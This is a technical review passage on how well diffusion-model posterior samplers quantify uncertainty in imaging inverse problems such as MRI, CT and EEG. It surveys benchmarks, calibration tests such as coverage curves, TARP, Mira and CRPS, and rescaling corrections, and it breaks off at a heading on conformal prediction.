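*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification of Plug-and-Play Diffusion Priors for Inverse Problems Solving* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine samplers in three classes. Posterior-targeting solvers (MCG-Diff, FPS-SMC and PnP-DM) converge to the true posterior under ideal conditions. Heuristic solvers (DPS, DAPS, DDRM, DDNM and DiffPIR) produce varied draws without that guarantee. The third class, MAP-like (from "maximum a posteriori"), contains only REDDiff, which searches for one highly probable image.

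They first used a 16-dimensional problem with a known posterior and a prior that was a mixture of two Gaussians. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 samples from this prior to keep errors in the learned prior small. In one test, the device measured every component with some noise. For each of 20 measurements, they took 100 draws from each sampler, computed 95% intervals and counted how often these contained the true values.

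Marginal coverage was close to 95% for DDRM, PnP-DM and MCG-Diff. It was far too low for FPS-SMC, DiffPIR, DDNM and DPS, and near zero for REDDiff, whose draws were almost identical. DAPS came closer to 95% than these, but only with much wider intervals. Several samplers had root-mean-square errors of about 0.5, yet their coverage ranged from about 10% to 95%. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a sampler's spread is right, even in a problem with no null space.

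In a second test, the device measured some components and left the others in the null space. MCG-Diff came closest to the correct variances, though its null-space variance was slightly too small. PnP-DM's variances were too large for both the measured and null-space components. DiffPIR and DDNM had nearly correct variances in the null space but too little variance in the measured components, where DAPS had much too much. The null-space variance of FPS-SMC was far too large because the algorithm relies on inverting an operator that has no inverse there.

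### The same scans with different samplers

Qiu and colleagues then ran five of the samplers on knee MRI with 4-fold undersampling and on CT with 20 views, drawing 100 images per scan. For each kind of scan, all five used the same network and the same recording, so there was only one correct variance. On the knee scan, the average pixel variance from DAPS was nearly five times that from PnP-DM. Raising the undersampling to 8-fold increased the variance for all five samplers, including those with the wrong scale.

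They also write that REDDiff repeatedly shows near-zero variance, but their main results for real scans do not support this. On the knee scan, its variance was 0.00125, higher than PnP-DM's 0.00098. On the CT scan, its variance was almost the same as that of DPS, and DAPS had the lowest. On five further knee images, REDDiff had by far the lowest variance on four but the highest on the fifth. Its 100 runs on that fifth image had a mean accuracy of 24.0 dB, with a standard deviation of 4.0 dB and a best run of 31.0 dB, so some runs probably failed. PnP-DM shows a similar pattern on another image. A map computed from such runs would show high uncertainty because the algorithm is unstable, regardless of how ambiguous the scan is.

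The CT experiment also tested a distribution shift. Qiu and colleagues applied a network trained on one collection of chest scans, without changes, to a scan from a second collection, of patients with lung cancer. The table compares this scan with one from the first collection. The changes in squared error are derived from the changes in average peak signal-to-noise ratio.

| Sampler | Loss of accuracy | Squared error | Pixel variance |
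|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 6.8 dB | × 4.7 | × 1.90 |
| REDDiff | 5.4 dB | × 3.5 | × 1.75 |
| PnP-DM | 3.6 dB | × 2.3 | × 1.41 |
| DAPS | 3.2 dB | × 2.1 | × 1.08 |
| DiffPIR | 3.1 dB | × 2.0 | × 1.07 |

On the unfamiliar scan, the variance rose less than the squared error for every sampler. Qiu and colleagues single out DAPS, whose squared error roughly doubled while its variance rose by 8% and did not increase at the tumour. They describe the other samplers as clearly more uncertain on this scan, but DiffPIR's variance rose even less than that of DAPS. Each comparison appears to use only two images, which may differ in difficulty for reasons other than unfamiliarity, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, all five samplers used the same prior on the same two images, so whether the spread widens on an unfamiliar patient depends partly on the sampler.

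### Larger tests against reference posteriors

Mixtures of a few Gaussians lack the extreme jumps of real images, so a sampler may do better on them than it would in practice. In *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion-Posterior-Sampling Algorithms*, Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2026) used Lévy processes, which here are signals of 64 values whose successive steps are independent and, in some versions, occasionally very large. Gibbs sampling can draw from the posterior of these signals without approximating the likelihood, by redrawing groups of variables in turn from their exact conditional distributions. They compared these reference draws with those of DPS, DiffPIR and DPnP on four problems, one of which, like MRI, recovers a signal from some of its Fourier coefficients.

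DiffPIR usually had the most accurate mean of the three. For Fourier measurements of signals with moderately heavy-tailed steps, its squared error was on average within 0.08 dB (about 2%) of the best possible. The highest-density regions computed from each sampler's draws should have contained the true signal with a stated probability, but those from DPS and DiffPIR almost never contained it. The exceptions were the two kinds of signal with the most extreme steps, for which DPS had coverage near 100% and DiffPIR's coverage was inconsistent. DPnP's coverage was closest to the stated probabilities, but usually below them.

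Even a moderate error in spread can push coverage close to zero, because these regions cover the whole signal at once. If the posterior is Gaussian in 64 dimensions and the draws are 30% too narrow in every direction, a nominal 90% region contains the true signal less than 1% of the time, while nominal 90% intervals for single values still contain the true value 75% of the time. The result shows that the draws were too concentrated, but not by how much.

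Zach and colleagues also replaced the learned denoiser with a nearly exact one. On one problem, this improved DPnP by 10.5 dB but made DiffPIR 13.6 dB worse until they retuned it. DiffPIR's original settings had evidently compensated for errors in the learned denoiser. A hospital that upgrades its denoiser therefore can't assume that the old sampler settings, or the old evidence about the spread, still apply.

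*PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured the error of the spread directly. It used four non-medical problems, which were to infer the permeability of porous material, the source of a physical field, the rock around stored carbon dioxide, and the structure of a light-scattering medium. For each problem, it compared eight solvers with a reference posterior built by slow but established methods, such as simulating many candidates and keeping those that fit the data.

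Even the best solver for each problem had a standard-deviation map that differed from the reference by 20% to 41%, relative to the overall size of the reference map. The lowest errors for the mean were 6% to 14%. In the plotted examples, which covered two solvers, both mostly underestimated the standard deviation. For one solver tested with different weights on the data, the best weight rose as the measurement noise fell, as theory predicts, but the weight that gave the best mean differed from the one that gave the best standard deviation. Stronger weighting improved the fit to the data but often made the variance too small. Tuning a single weight for accuracy, which is common practice for DPS, can therefore produce the wrong spread even when the physics model is correct.

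### What convergence guarantees cost

Switching to a sampler that provably converges to the posterior may not correct the spread. The proofs assume a perfect score and unlimited computation, and the spread can be badly wrong while the algorithm is still far from that limit.

MCG-Diff and FPS-SMC run many candidate images, called particles, in parallel. At each step, they copy the candidates that fit the data well and discard the others. With too few particles, nearly all the remaining candidates come from a single earlier one, and the spread collapses. Qiu and colleagues saw this in a simulated task that reconstructs cells from scattered waves. When they halved the number of receivers, the variance should have risen, but it fell by about 80% for both samplers. Raising the number of particles from 16 or 20 to 64 then quadrupled the variance but changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 dB, so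 an accuracy test would not have shown that more particles were needed.

PnP-DM splits the unknown image into two copies and alternates between drawing one to fit the data and the other to fit the prior. A parameter ρ sets how far apart the copies may be. For a direct measurement like that of a, splitting the image has the same effect as adding ρ² to the noise variance. With ρ = 0.5, the posterior variance of a would be 0.33 instead of 0.2, and with ρ = 0.1 it would be 0.206. A smaller ρ is therefore more accurate, but it makes the copies move in smaller steps, so the sampler needs more iterations to explore the posterior.

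Blumenthal and colleagues avoid the intractable integral in another way. They observe that a sampler does not have to follow the true posterior at intermediate noise levels, as long as it ends at the right distribution. They therefore multiply the noisy prior at every level by the exact likelihood of a clean image, p(y | x). The sampler takes several Langevin steps at each level, and each step moves the image along the score and adds new random noise.

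This is slow without further measures because the step size has to suit the most tightly constrained direction. Suppose the data constrain one direction to a standard deviation of 0.01 and another only to 1. Steps small enough for the first would need about 10,000 times as many iterations to explore the second. Blumenthal and colleagues use preconditioning, which scales the steps separately for each direction, with small steps in directions the data constrain tightly and large steps in directions constrained mainly by the prior. In a two-dimensional example, this reduced the number of steps per noise level from 500 to 10.

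On brain scans of a healthy volunteer, their method was faster than DPS and a third sampler, and more accurate on the undersampled Cartesian scans. It used the same step size and number of iterations throughout. A draw took about 240 network evaluations of 4.5 milliseconds each. The measured noise level alone sets the balance between prior and data, which removes the need to tune ζ. This is the best answer so far to the complaint that sampler settings determine the spread in MRI. But the tests on scans compared the reconstructions with fully sampled images and did not compare the standard-deviation maps with a reference posterior.

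The finite step size can also bias the spread. If the posterior is Gaussian and the preconditioner matches its variance in some direction, repeated Langevin steps of size γ converge to a variance 1/(1 − γ/2) times the correct one in that direction. For the step size of 0.5 that Blumenthal and colleagues chose, this factor is 4/3, which makes the standard deviation about 15% too large. The bias is smaller in directions where the preconditioner makes the steps shorter relative to the posterior's width, but a few short steps may not explore those directions fully.

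Holliber, Blumenthal and Uecker, in *Unadjusted Langevin Sampling for Uncertainty Estimation in MRI Reconstruction*, predicted the difference between the sampled distribution and the true posterior and confirmed it numerically. For a basic reconstruction, they could relate the variance maps to those from an established method that repeatedly adds artificial noise to the data, but only with correctly chosen parameters. A spread map therefore depends on the sampler settings, including the number of steps, so a correction fitted at one setting may not hold at another.

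### Errors in the scanner model

Even a perfect sampler conditions on the forward operator and noise level that the software assumes. In MRI, the software usually estimates the coil sensitivities from a few fully sampled lines in the centre of k-space. The patient may also move, which changes how later measurements relate to the image. Blumenthal and colleagues state that their method assumes correct coil sensitivities and Gaussian noise, and that motion and interference spikes violate the model.

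The spread may not reflect such an error, for example when the assumed noise level is wrong. In the two-variable example, the software assumes a noise variance of 0.25 and reports a standard deviation of 0.45 for a. If the true noise variance is 1, the reported standard deviation is still 0.45, but the root-mean-square error rises to 0.82. Comparing the measured components of the draws with the recording can reveal some such errors.

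An error in the operator matters most when the noise is low. Suppose the noise standard deviation is only 0.05, and the device's gain is 1.1 instead of the assumed 1. For a patient with a = 2, the recording is about 2.2, so the posterior mean is about 2.19 and the spread is 0.05. The error is nearly four times the spread, and all the draws share it because they all assume a gain of 1. A less noisy device would narrow the spread without reducing the error.

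The remedy is to treat the uncertain properties of the scanner, ψ, as additional unknowns. The law of total variance then gives the same kind of split as it did for the network's weights:

Var(x | y) = E[Var(x | y, ψ) | y] + Var(E[x | y, ψ] | y)

A spread map with a fixed ψ estimates only the variance inside the first term. Blind samplers estimate ψ along with the image. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, instead average the likelihood over a known distribution of ψ. Their uncertainty-aware likelihood replaces the noise covariance Σ with

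S(x) = Σ + J(x) Σψ J(x)ᵀ

where Σψ is the covariance of the scanner properties and J(x) describes how the recording of image x changes with them. If the gain in the last example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of the recording becomes 0.0025 + 0.01a². For a = 2, the spread is then about 0.2 instead of 0.05, in proportion to the actual error.

The added covariance depends on the candidate image and applies only to patterns of mismatch that an error in ψ could cause. This structure improved the results when Shangguan and Goyal restored motion-blurred photographs. The ordinary PnP-DM sampler had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.132, where lower is better. Adding the same total variance uniformly reduced the score to 0.059, and using the structured covariance reduced it to 0.031.

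The gains in medical imaging were much smaller. For CT, accounting for variation in the detector's calibration images, estimated from 20 bright and 20 dark frames, lowered the score by about 3%. For MRI, modelling uncertain coil sensitivities lowered it by only about 0.15%, although accuracy improved on 47 of 50 scans. The formula is exact in the MRI case, so the small gain suggests that coil errors contributed little to the total error on those scans. On an ultrasound test object, allowing for an uncertain speed of sound raised the contrast-to-noise ratio from 9.9 to 12.4 dB.

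The scores also depend on accuracy, so a better score does not show that the spread is correct. The method leaves the sampler's own approximations in place. In CT, Shangguan and Goyal rescaled the weighted mismatch to its original size, so the added uncertainty changed which mismatches the sampler corrected but not the overall strength of the correction. This may have kept the draws from spreading as widely as they should. The method took up to three times as long as the original samplers, except in one case where it took about seven times as long.

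The larger difficulty is describing the errors in advance. A hospital can measure a detector's variation by repeating its calibration, but a patient's movement differs from scan to scan, and any error left out of ψ adds nothing to the spread. Likewise, if a network is trained on simulated pairs that all use the same speed of sound or coil sensitivities, the learned spread omits the uncertainty in those values. Drawing new values for each training pair would include it, provided their distribution matches the variation in the clinic.

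## Tests of whether the spread is calibrated

A spread map can look normal and still be wrong because of the training population, the training method, the sampler or the scanner model. A group with reference images, such as fully sampled MRI scans, can compare the draws with them. Several tests do this, but they measure different properties, so a model can pass one and fail another.

### Correlation, average size and stated probabilities

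Authors who call a spread map reliable may mean that the spread is larger where the error is larger, that it equals the typical error on average, or that its stated probabilities hold for every kind of patient. Papers often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

Spread can correlate perfectly with error and still be far too small. Suppose the spread in four regions of an image is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, so the map ranks the regions perfectly. But every error is ten times the spread, so an interval of two spreads either side of the mean misses the true value in all four regions. Wu and colleagues gave this correlational kind of evidence for *DiffSOS*, a match between the variance map and the error map.

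A spread with the right average size can also mislead. Suppose a model's spread is 5 for every patient. Half the patients are easy cases, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, and the other half are difficult cases, with a standard deviation of 7. The root-mean-square error over all patients is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, which matches the spread. Yet the nominal 95% interval contains the truth for nearly all the easy cases but only 84% of the difficult ones.

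A clinician who takes "95%" to apply to the individual patient being scanned needs conditional coverage, which is the strongest claim and the hardest to test.

### Spread against error in bins

One test of the average size of the spread uses held-out patients with reference images. At every pixel, it computes the mean of K draws, the error of that mean, and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the draws (dividing by K − 1). It then groups the pixels into bins by spread and computes the root-mean-square error in each bin. For a correct model, the spread-error identity implies that this error is √(1 + 1/K) times the spread, or about 5% more for ten draws. In the four-region example, the errors plotted against the spread would lie on a straight line with a slope of 10 instead of about 1.

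Binning pixels by their estimated spread can mislead if there are few draws. Suppose the true spread is 1 at every pixel. With ten draws, the estimated spread varies by about 24% from pixel to pixel by chance, so some pixels land in a bin near 0.75 and others in one near 1.25. The error is about 1.05 in both bins, so a perfect model looks overconfident where its estimated spread is low and underconfident where it is high. To avoid this, one can assign pixels to bins using half of the draws and compute the mean and spread from the other half.

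Binning shows whether the spread is wrongly scaled, even if the error affects only large or small spreads. It cannot separate the easy cases from the difficult ones in the example above, because they all have a spread of 5 and fall into the same bin. It also doesn't test the shape of the distribution. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a model that draws from a Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 has the right spread, although almost all its draws are values the pixel never takes.

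### Coverage curves

A coverage curve tests whether regions built from the draws contain the truth as often as their stated probabilities imply. For each held-out patient, the evaluator uses the draws to build a region with stated probability α and records whether it contains the truth. The fraction of patients whose region contains the truth is the marginal coverage at α. Plotting this fraction against α gives a curve that follows the diagonal if marginal coverage is correct, falls below it if the regions are too small, and rises above it if they are too large.

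In *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026) summarise the deviation by the area between the curve and the diagonal. Among models with good coverage, they prefer the one with the narrowest regions.

For a single pixel, the region can be the interval between two of the sorted draws. The number of draws limits the probabilities one can test this way. The truth and K draws from a correct model are equally likely to fall in any order, so the truth lies outside the range of the draws with probability 2/(K + 1). The range of ten draws therefore contains the truth only 82% of the time, and a 95% interval needs at least 39 draws.

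For a whole image, a common choice is the highest-density region, which is the smallest region with probability α. Finding it requires the probability density of each image, which GANs and most diffusion samplers do not provide. One can instead construct a ball around the mean image from the draws alone, widening it until it contains a fraction α of them.

In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) tested five methods with regions of these two kinds. They blurred small photographs, added noise, and used each method to recover the originals. They repeated the experiment 2,500 times, which took about 1,100 GPU hours.

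| Method | Accuracy | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random-field prior | 30.1 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Total-variation prior | 31.7 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned convex prior | 32.0 dB | 91.2% | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| Plug-and-play Langevin sampler | 33.0 dB | 89.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| DDRM (diffusion) | 43.0 dB | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

DDRM produced by far the most accurate images, but its 95% regions almost never contained the true image. The total-variation prior, a traditional method that favours smooth patches with sharp edges, had regions so large that they always contained the true image. The learned convex prior and the Langevin sampler came closest to being calibrated, with regions that were too large at the 80% level and too small at the 99% level.

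As in Zach and colleagues' tests of whole signals, coverage near zero does not show how far the spread was off. If the errors in the 27,648 values (96 × 96 pixels in three colours) were independent and equally large, a spread only 5% too narrow would reduce the coverage of a 95% ball to almost zero.

The procedure is also biased, because Thong and colleagues used the same 100 DDRM draws to set both the centre and the radius of the ball, and draws lie closer to their own mean than the truth does. With independent errors, even a perfect model would reach only about 24% coverage at the 95% level. The observed coverage was far lower still, so DDRM was overconfident, but the test probably exaggerates the problem. This may partly explain why Qiu and colleagues found that DDRM's marginal coverage was close to 95% when they tested intervals for single values in a 16-dimensional problem.

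### Why correct marginal coverage is weak evidence

A model that does not use the measurement can still have perfect marginal coverage. If it returns the prior for every patient, its 95% region is the same for everyone, and 95% of the population lies inside it by definition. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan et al., 2023) shows this for highest-density regions.

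In the two-variable example, suppose the device records a exactly. The correct distribution of b then has mean 0.8a and variance 0.36. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, so its 95% interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96 for every patient. It contains the true b for 95% of all patients, but for 99.9% of those with a = 0 and only 73% of those with a = 2.

Many other wrong models pass. Remy and colleagues show that in Gaussian problems, a model that depends on the measurement in the wrong way still has correct marginal coverage if extra variance makes up for the error in its mean. In the two-variable example, this is true of any model that gives b a mean of wa and a variance of 0.36 + (0.8 − w)². The model is the correct posterior when w = 0.8 and the prior when w = 0. With w = −0.8, it gets the direction of the association wrong but still passes, with a variance of 2.92.

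Errors at different measurements can also cancel. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally common measurements. The model's 50% region contains the truth 70% of the time for one and 30% for the other, which averages to 50%. The errors cancel at every level, so the whole coverage curve lies on the diagonal even though the model is wrong for every patient. Thong and colleagues concede that their own test has this weakness, but consider it minor while so many methods fail even on average.

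Coverage for a single recording can be checked directly only in simulations where the posterior is known. Otherwise, the check would require many patients with the same recording, but a test set contains only one true image per recording. That image lies either inside the region or outside it, so the observed coverage is 100% or 0%. Scanning one patient many times does not help, because the recording changes each time while the true image stays the same.

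With real data, one can instead group similar cases and check coverage within each group. Baattrup and colleagues recommend doing this with bins defined, for example, by signal-to-noise ratio, because overall coverage can hide failures in some bins. Errors are less likely to cancel out within narrower bins, but each bin then contains fewer patients.

A correct posterior has the right coverage in any group defined by the recording, but not necessarily in a group defined by the true image. In the earlier lesion example, 1 in 100 patients with a given recording has a lesion, which raises a pixel from 0 to 100. An interval that contains only the value 0 covers the truth for 99% of these patients, but for none of those with the lesion. Low coverage inside lesions, which Tricard and colleagues measured, therefore does not by itself prove that a posterior is wrong. A radiologist would still want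 to know about it, because the scan is meant to find patients with lesions.

### Ranking the truth among the draws

Simulation-based calibration compares the true image with the model's draws on a quantity computed from each image, such as tumour volume. For each patient, the test counts how many of L draws have a smaller value than the truth. If the model is correct, this count, called the rank, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to L, so a histogram of ranks over many patients should be flat. If the draws vary too little, the truth often lies beyond all of them and the ranks pile up at both ends, whereas too much variation makes them pile up in the middle. Ranks pile up near 0 if the draws are systematically too high, and near L if they are too low.

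The rank test requires only one true image per patient and no densities, but it checks only the chosen quantity. In the folded MRI scan, the brightnesses at two points must add up to 10. A model that draws each brightness from the right distribution, but independently of the other, passes a rank test at both points. If each brightness has a standard deviation of 1.4, the sum has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0, which a rank test of the sum would reveal. A model that ignores the scan and samples from the prior also passes for any quantity that depends on the image alone, because that quantity has the same distribution across patients in the true images and the draws.

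Testing every dimension separately leads to false alarms. The EEG problem has at least 4,639 invisible patterns, so a perfect model would fail about 230 or more tests at the 5% level. Guo and colleagues therefore ranked two summary quantities for this problem.

They simulated brain activity as one to three patches of cortex with random positions, sizes, strengths and signs, and computed the noisy voltages at the 60 electrodes. One network estimated the visible component of the 4,699 sources from the voltages, and a second generated the null-space component from the visible one. They trained several versions of each network and closely examined two combinations that shared a diffusion model for the visible component. One used a diffusion model for the null space, and the other used a VAE.

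On 450 held-out cases, the mean of 200 draws correlated with the true sources at an average of 0.698 for the combination with the diffusion model and 0.693 for the one with the VAE. These correlations measure the accuracy of the mean image, not how well the spread tracks the error. Across the combinations, accuracy depended mainly on the network for the visible component, so choosing the most accurate combination would hardly test the null-space network.

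For the rank test, Guo and colleagues gave each null-space network the true visible component. They ranked the overall magnitude of the null-space component and its largest value divided by that magnitude, which is high when activity is concentrated in few places. Both models failed on both quantities. The diffusion model's draws were usually too large and the VAE's too small, and both models' draws were more diffuse than the true patches.

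The VAE's failure was also visible in its spread map, which was uniformly low across the cortex. The diffusion model's map looked plausible, with more variance in deep regions and along the midline, where EEG is less sensitive. A plausible map is therefore poor evidence that the probabilities are right. The histograms were close to flat in the Gaussian simulation, where the diffusion model's variances were nearly exact, so the test was not simply too strict. But a magnitude can be too large without the variance being too large, because the expected squared magnitude also includes the squared mean.

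### Balls around reference points

Lemos and colleagues introduced Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), which rank whole images by their distance from a reference image r, chosen for each patient. For each patient, f is the fraction of draws that are closer to r than the true image is. If the model is correct, f is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The distribution of f across patients gives a coverage curve for balls centred on r.

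The test was tried on images of distant galaxies distorted by gravitational lensing, with 256 unknown pixel values, 500 simulated cases and 1,000 draws per case. It distinguished an exact sampler from a slightly biased diffusion sampler. In a simpler problem, it also detected a bias designed to leave highest-density coverage unchanged.

Lemos and colleagues prove that a model equals the true posterior if this coverage is correct for every rule that assigns reference points to measurements. A practical test can try only some rules, and a model that returns the prior passes if the reference point r does not depend on the measurement. They show this in a one-dimensional example, in which the prior fails the test once they place r near one of the recorded values.

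The two-variable example shows why this works. Let r be a number of very large magnitude with the same sign as a. The true b tends to have that sign too, but draws from the prior do not. On average, only 31% of the draws are closer to r than the true b is, instead of 50%.

A single rule can still miss errors that cancel between measurements. In the example from Remy and colleagues, coverage under one rule is 0.7 at the first measurement and 0.3 at the second. If a second rule gave 0.6 and 0.4, both rules would average to the correct 0.5. But using the original rule at the first measurement and the new rule at the second would give (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, which reveals the error.

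Remy and colleagues therefore split the measurements into two groups at random and shift the reference points differently in each. They repeat this with many splits and score each split separately, because pooling the results would let errors cancel again. In MRI, the reference image can be a crude reconstruction from the recording plus a random displacement. They prove that only the true posterior has correct coverage for every rule in a sufficiently rich family of this kind, and base their coverage loss on this result. A test on a limited number of patients can show only that the errors are small for the rules tested.

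TARP produces a curve, which makes it hard to rank several imperfect models. *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score, also called Mira. The method picks a random centre and one draw from the model, and takes the ball around the centre that just reaches this draw. If n of N further draws lie inside the ball, its score is (n + 1)/(N + 2) when the truth is also inside and (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) when the truth is outside. The final score is the average over many balls and patients.

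For a correct model, the probability λ that the ball contains a draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the truth lies inside with the same probability. With many draws, the expected score is therefore

∫₀¹ [λ² + (1 − λ)²] dλ = 2/3

Scores below 2/3 suggest that the model is overconfident, and scores above 2/3 suggest that it is underconfident. No model has an expected score below 1/2. The theoretical standard error for L patients is √(1/(18L)), or about 0.024 for 100 patients.

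Sharief and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect model can also score 2/3. Averaged over the size of the ball, a patient's expected score is 1/2 + f(1 − f), where f is again the fraction of draws closer to the centre than the truth. The overall score therefore depends only on the average of f(1 − f). This average is 1/6 if f is uniform, but it is also about 1/6 if f is 0.21 for every patient, which would be a severe bias. Bias tends to lower the score and excess spread tends to raise it, so a model with both faults can score exactly 2/3. The prior also scores 2/3 if the centres do not depend on the measurement. Sharief and colleagues also describe a version of the test that only a correct model can pass, but it needs more samples.

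The overconfident diffusion models that Remy and colleagues trained for knee MRI, wave scattering and fluid flow had Mira scores between 0.51 and 0.61. The MRI results show that TARP and Mira can disagree. Among the retrained models, the one trained with the energy score had the smallest TARP error, but its Mira score still indicated overconfidence. Only the model trained with the coverage loss had a Mira score in the range expected of a correct model.

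### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a predicted distribution a penalty that depends on the true value. It is strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the prediction equals the true distribution. The energy score and its one-dimensional version, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), are both strictly proper. If all the draws are identical, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it puts generative models and ordinary reconstructions on the same scale.

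Baattrup and colleagues give an example in which root-mean-square error and CRPS rank two models in opposite order. In their test problem, z lies between −5 and 5, and the device records z² plus noise, so the sign of z is unknown. A network trained to minimise squared error returned roughly zero for every case. Its root-mean-square error was better than that of draws from a normalizing flow (2.9 compared with 4.1), but its CRPS was worse (2.49 compared with 1.29).

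A third model, which could produce only a single Gaussian, had a smaller coverage error than the flow (0.006 against 0.012), but its CRPS was worse, at 1.51, because it could not represent two separate peaks. The coverage errors were small partly because Baattrup and colleagues used a conformal method, which adjusts the regions using held-out cases.

A scoring rule has no fixed passing score, because the lowest achievable score depends on the unknown posterior. It also combines accuracy and spread in one number, so a model with an accurate mean can score well even if its spread is wrong. The table compares four models of *b* in the two-variable example when *a* is known exactly. The Mira scores assume a distant centre that does not depend on *a*.

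| Model of b | Error ÷ spread | Coverage at 95%, all patients | Coverage at 95%, a = 2 | Mira | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 1 | 95% | 95% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Mean 0.3a, variance 0.61 | 1 | 95% | 81% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Prior | 1 | 95% | 73% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Correct mean, half the spread | 2 | 67% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The CRPS distinguishes the correct posterior from the two wrong models that have perfect marginal coverage. But the overconfident model's score is only about 8% worse than the best possible, even though that model's 95% intervals miss the truth for a third of patients. A useful evaluation needs both measures, because choosing by the CRPS alone could favour an overconfident model, and choosing by marginal coverage alone could favour one that ignores the scan.

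### A check that needs no ground truth

All of these tests require reference images, which hospitals do not have for routine accelerated scans. *Measured-Subspace Consistency* (Lee and Choi, 2026) proposes a check that works without them. The check converts each draw into the k-space data that the scanner would record and computes the standard deviation of each coefficient across the draws. It then averages these standard deviations separately over the coefficients that the scanner measured and those that it skipped. If the measurements are noiseless, the average over the measured coefficients should be zero, because the data determine them. With noise, a correct posterior can vary in those coefficients by up to the noise level.

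Lee and Choi applied the check to six diffusion samplers on knee and brain scans, mostly with eight draws per scan. DPS and two other samplers only steer the draws towards the data, and their draws varied considerably in the measured coefficients. Part of the uncertainty in their maps therefore came from variation in values that the scanner had already recorded. The other three samplers keep the draws much closer to the recorded data, and their draws varied far less in these coefficients.

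They also tested a simple correction, which replaces the measured coefficients of each finished draw with the recorded ones. For DPS, this reduced the variation in those coefficients by a median factor of 16.5 across five types of brain scan. Some variation remains because combining several coils into one image mixes measured and skipped data. The correction preserved at least 98% of the variation in the skipped coefficients in the two settings where they checked this.

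If noise is negligible, every correct posterior passes this check, but so do many wrong ones. As a control, Lee and Choi enforced the recorded values without a random sampler. Variation in the measured coefficients fell almost to zero, but variation in the skipped coefficients also fell, to less than 8% of DPS's. On one type of brain scan, the control was as accurate as DPS (27.92 dB against 27.91 dB). It would therefore have passed both this check and an accuracy comparison while showing almost none of the ambiguity.

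The check does not test the prior either. The brain experiments used a network trained only on knees, yet draws from the three samplers that stay close to the data still varied little in the measured coefficients. In the two-variable example, the model trained at a correlation of 0.99 would also pass, despite its narrow spread. The check also measures only whether the draws agree with each other. If they all have the same wrong value for a measured coefficient, the variation is zero, so one should also compare the draws with the recording.

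When noise is substantial, very low variation in the measured coefficients is a fault. In the two-variable example with a noise variance of 0.25, forcing every draw to match the recording would set a equal to y, so a would have zero spread but an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Lee and Choi acknowledge that their correction removes legitimate variation due to noise and call the resulting bias conservative, but a spread smaller than the error is overconfident. A hospital using this check on noisy scans should therefore compare the variation with the scanner's measured noise level instead of aiming for zero.

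## Correcting the spread with held-out cases

A group that has reference images can use them to correct the spread as well as test it. On this view, the cause of the error in the raw spread does not matter as long as held-out cases show its size. Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues (2023) take this position explicitly in *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model*. They hope that a diffusion model's draws approximate the posterior, but their guarantees do not assume it.

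### Rescaling the spread to match the error

The simplest correction fits a straight line between spread and error. Ray and Jug (2026), in *BEACON*, did this for a flow-matching model that removes haze from microscope images or increases their resolution. They drew 50 restorations of each image, sorted the pixels by spread into 50 equally filled bins, and computed the root-mean-square spread and error in every bin. Using validation images, they fitted

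error ≈ α × spread + β

and applied this line to the spread on test images, leaving the restorations themselves unchanged.

The correction worked best on two collections of organoid images. The raw spread there was too small, and the shortfall grew as the spread increased. Rescaling brought the spread close to the error except in the most uncertain bins. In images of the endoplasmic reticulum, a membrane network inside cells, the raw spread was too small at intermediate values and too large at high ones, so a straight line left substantial deviations. In images of microtubules, the raw spread was already about right at low and intermediate values, and rescaling made it too large in the low bins. Ray and Jug conclude that one global line does not ensure agreement in every bin. They had only two validation images for each organoid collection, so those fits used many pixels but very few specimens.

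A single factor has other limits that do not show up in bins. If a collapsed model has zero spread, multiplying by any factor leaves it at zero, and adding an offset gives every pixel the same uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model has a spread of 5 for both easy and difficult cases. That spread already matches the average error, so the best factor is 1 and the spread remains too small for the difficult cases.

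The correction can be large when the test data come from a new source. In *Multi-model ocean oxygen fields predicted by conditional diffusion models*, Vogt and Zanna (2026) trained diffusion models on simulations from several climate models to predict ocean oxygen from temperature and salinity, leaving out one climate model at a time for testing. The draws were far too narrow, so Vogt and Zanna scaled the spread at each location by a separate factor, fitted using only the errors on the other climate models. The median factor was about 12. Marginal coverage of the 96% interval rose from 21% to 87%, and the continuous ranked probability score improved for 11 of the 14 climate models.

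After this correction, the ratio of spread to error averaged 1.0 but still ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 across individual climate models. Vogt and Zanna therefore warn against treating the corrected spread as the uncertainty for any one model. If hospitals differ as much as climate models do, a factor fitted at several hospitals could leave the spread at only a fifth of the error at a new hospital.

Rescaling can also make the draws invalid as images. In the folded MRI scan, the brightnesses at two points must add up to 10, and the draws had a mean of (7, 3). Doubling the deviations from this mean turns the draw (9, 1) into (11, −1), which still fits the data but has a negative brightness. If the factor is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second, the draw becomes (9, −1), which adds up to 8 and no longer fits the data. A corrected spread is therefore safer for computing an interval than for generating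 new images.

### Conformal prediction for one quantity

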